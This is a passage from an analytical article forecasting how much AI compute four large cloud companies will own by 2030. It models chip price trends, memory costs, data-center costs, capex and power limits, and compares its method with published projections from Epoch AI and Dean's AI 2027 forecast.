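| 16-bit speed per chip, regardless of price | 1.36 |

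The third row compares Epoch AI's H100 price of $30,000 in 2023 with the B300's $17,100 per H100e. Epoch AI found the 36% annual rise in the last row across many generations of AI hardware. The fixed-precision rates are all between 1.3 and 1.4, so extending the 1.49 trend would overstate H100e unless future chips also improve faster in 8-bit.

Changes in chip design can produce large gains that are hard to repeat. Epoch AI reports that the H100 is 59 times as fast in an 8-bit format as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Using numbers a quarter as long would explain a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of about 15 comes mainly from circuits built for AI calculations. Formats are now down to 4 bits, so they can be halved at most twice more.

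### Memory costs and Rubin

The rise in memory's share of AI chip component spending, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, is probably real. Epoch AI's ranges for the two figures, 48–56% and 60–67%, don't overlap, though they account only for uncertainty in memory costs. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

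Part of this rise reflects more memory per chip, which improves performance in ways H100e doesn't measure. But higher memory prices can cancel much of a year's progress in performance per dollar. If memory is 63% of a chip's component cost and its price rises by 30%, the components cost 19% more, and at a constant percentage margin the chip's price also rises by 19%. A 1.4-fold gain in performance per dollar then shrinks to 1.4 ÷ 1.19, or about 1.18-fold.

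Memory contracts are mostly private, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its April guidance to higher component prices, and TrendForce expects component costs to keep raising the average price of server racks in 2027. Both suggest that chip prices per H100e will fall more slowly than usual for at least another year.

Rubin could offset this. At Morgan Stanley's expected price of $55,000, a Rubin GPU with 1.45 times Blackwell's 8-bit speed would leave the worked example's price of $15,000 per H100e unchanged. In April 2025, Dean projected that Rubin would be about 2.4 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit. If the same ratio holds in 8-bit, the price falls 40%, to about $9,100 per H100e. A single chip generation can therefore bring anything from no improvement in price per H100e to more than a year's worth.

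### Three price paths

Small differences in the annual gain compound, so gains of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 times a year become 2.1, 3.8 and 6.6 times over four years. The low path represents continued memory shortages, the middle path is slightly above the fixed-precision trend, and the high path is near the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

The cost of the rest of the data center needs to be projected separately from the cost of chips. The corrected 2026 estimate implies about $157 billion of chip spending for 13.1 million H100e, or $12,000 each. Chips are about 40% of the cost of an AI data center, so everything else adds about $18,000 per H100e, bringing the full cost to $30,000.

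These other costs also fall over time as newer chips need less power per H100e. Dean projected that data center power per H100e would fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, or by a factor of 1.24 a year. Dean's figures for Nvidia's leading chips imply a slower decline, by a factor of 1.16 a year. The scenarios use 1.2 in all three price paths and assume that each watt of capacity costs the same to build.

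| Annual gain for chips | Gain over four years | Chip price per H100e in 2030, $ | Other costs, $ | Full cost, $ | Gain in full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 5,800 | 8,700 | 14,500 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.8 | 3,100 | 8,700 | 11,800 | 2.5 |
| 1.6 | 6.6 | 1,800 | 8,700 | 10,500 | 2.9 |

By 2030, chips cost three times as much on the slowest path as on the fastest, but the full cost differs by less than 40% between the two.

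### The 2030 stock

The calculation combines the stock equation with the full-cost method:

**2030 stock = stock at end of 2026 + sum over 2027–2030 of (AI capex ÷ full cost per H100e) − retirements**

Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers' 71% share is about 14 million, or roughly 13 million without Oracle. Adding the 13.1 million bought in 2026 to that 13 million gives a starting stock of 26 million.

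At $30,000 per H100e, the 2026 purchases account for $393 billion, or 54% of the four companies' capex. The rest pays for warehouses, ordinary servers and buildings for later years. The scenarios keep the AI share at 54%. In the consensus path with the middle price, for example, 2027 capex is $1,030 billion, of which $556 billion goes to AI. At a full cost of $23,600 per H100e, that buys 23.6 million H100e.

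The table shows the compute the four companies own at the end of 2030, before retirements, in millions of H100e:

| Spending path | Chips improve 1.2 times a year | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 111 | 124 | 133 |
| Consensus | 152 | **172** | 186 |
| Growth | 225 | 258 | 282 |

The middle cell is 6.6 times the 2026 stock, which implies growth of about 1.6 times a year. Even the highest cell implies only 1.8 times a year, whereas the world's stock tripled in 2025. Compute growth slows in every scenario because spending no longer rises by 70% or more each year. With flat spending, the stock still more than quadruples because the companies keep adding better chips to those they already own.

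Moving from flat spending to the growth path roughly doubles the result, while moving from the slowest price path to the fastest adds only 20–26%, so a forecaster with limited time should work on the spending path first.

Other assumptions also matter:

- **Building costs.** If all costs fell as fast as chip prices, the middle cell would be 221 million, 29% too high. With chips improving 1.6 times a year, the consensus result would be 317 million instead of 186 million.
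- **AI share of capex.** Raising it from 54% to 65% would bring the middle cell to about 201 million.
- **Service life.** If chips last five years, retirements reduce the middle cell by 8%. If they last three, they reduce it by 29%.
- **Delay.** With a one-quarter lag, roughly 6–12% of the owned compute would still be waiting to enter service at the end of 2030.

Electric power is a more serious objection to the higher rows. If an H100e needs 0.9 kilowatts of IT power in 2026 and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.2 each year, the middle cell requires about 80 gigawatts of new IT power, or 104 gigawatts including cooling and losses. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all the world's data centers will increase their electricity use from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment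 By 2030* (2026) reports a later projection of about 1,000 terawatt-hours.

An increase of 465–515 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 53–59 gigawatts. If the four companies' new sites drew 70% of their capacity on average, they would use 73 gigawatts in the middle cell's scenario, more than the projected increase for everyone, and about 49 gigawatts on the flat path. Either the IEA's projection is too low, or power shortages will keep the companies from turning the consensus spending into this much compute.

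### How published projections make these choices

Published projections differ mainly in whether they begin with spending or with chip production. Epoch AI's article on frontier labs and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) begin with spending. Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario and the Europe 2031 scenario's *Compute Forecast* begin with chip production, as did an earlier Epoch AI study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) test several trends or scenarios.

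| Projection | Main inputs | Role of spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, frontier labs | Capex growth of 70% a year, chips about 30% more cost-effective a year | Direct input | Compute grows 2–3 times a year while the trend lasts |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending | Direct input, for one user of compute | Growth slows from about 2028 |
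| Dean, AI 2027 | Chip production up 1.65 times a year, efficiency up 1.35 times | Follows from the chip forecast | 100 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031 | Limits on chipmaking equipment | None | About 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031 |
| Epoch AI, scaling study | Packaging and memory capacity | Not an input to the chip estimate | 100 million H100e for training by 2030, range 20–400 million |
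| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Existing trends | Check on whether the trends are feasible | Exponential growth likely continues to 2030 |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | Scenarios for chip production and prices | Check on whether a scenario is plausible | 6 to about 80 times the 2025 level by 2030 |

Epoch AI's direct method is the simplest. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2, the low end of its range. Epoch AI warns that capex may not keep growing quickly after 2026. It calculates that capex would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for compute to grow fourfold annually. That would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

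Dean works in the opposite direction, from chip production to spending. Dean assumes that packaging and memory capacity doubles each year, then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives a factor of about 1.65. Multiplying this by a 1.35-fold gain in efficiency means total compute grows about 2.25-fold a year. Dean then multiplies the number of new H100 equivalents by the full cost of each to get spending, which reaches $1 trillion in 2027. Dean uses announced capex only to divide the 2025 total among companies. For Microsoft, Dean assumed that 70% of $80 billion would go to AI servers.

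Dean's forecast of the chip count has held up better than the forecast of cost. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. For 2026, Dean forecast a full cost of $20,000 per H100e, a third less than the $30,000 in the scenarios here. Dean also forecast world spending of $600 billion that year, while Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

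Each approach's estimate can limit the other's, because companies can't buy chips that nobody makes or that they can't pay for. Dean expected wafer shortages to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With the same efficiency gains, that would bring the world's stock to roughly 660 million H100e by the end of 2030. The Europe 2031 forecast implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030, which would power about 380 million H100e at the middle scenario's average power per H100e.

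If the four companies owned half of the world's compute, these supply limits would allow them 190–330 million H100e. The consensus row is below that range, so money would limit their compute before chip production did. The growth row is inside the range, and a forecaster who uses it should explain where the chips would come from.
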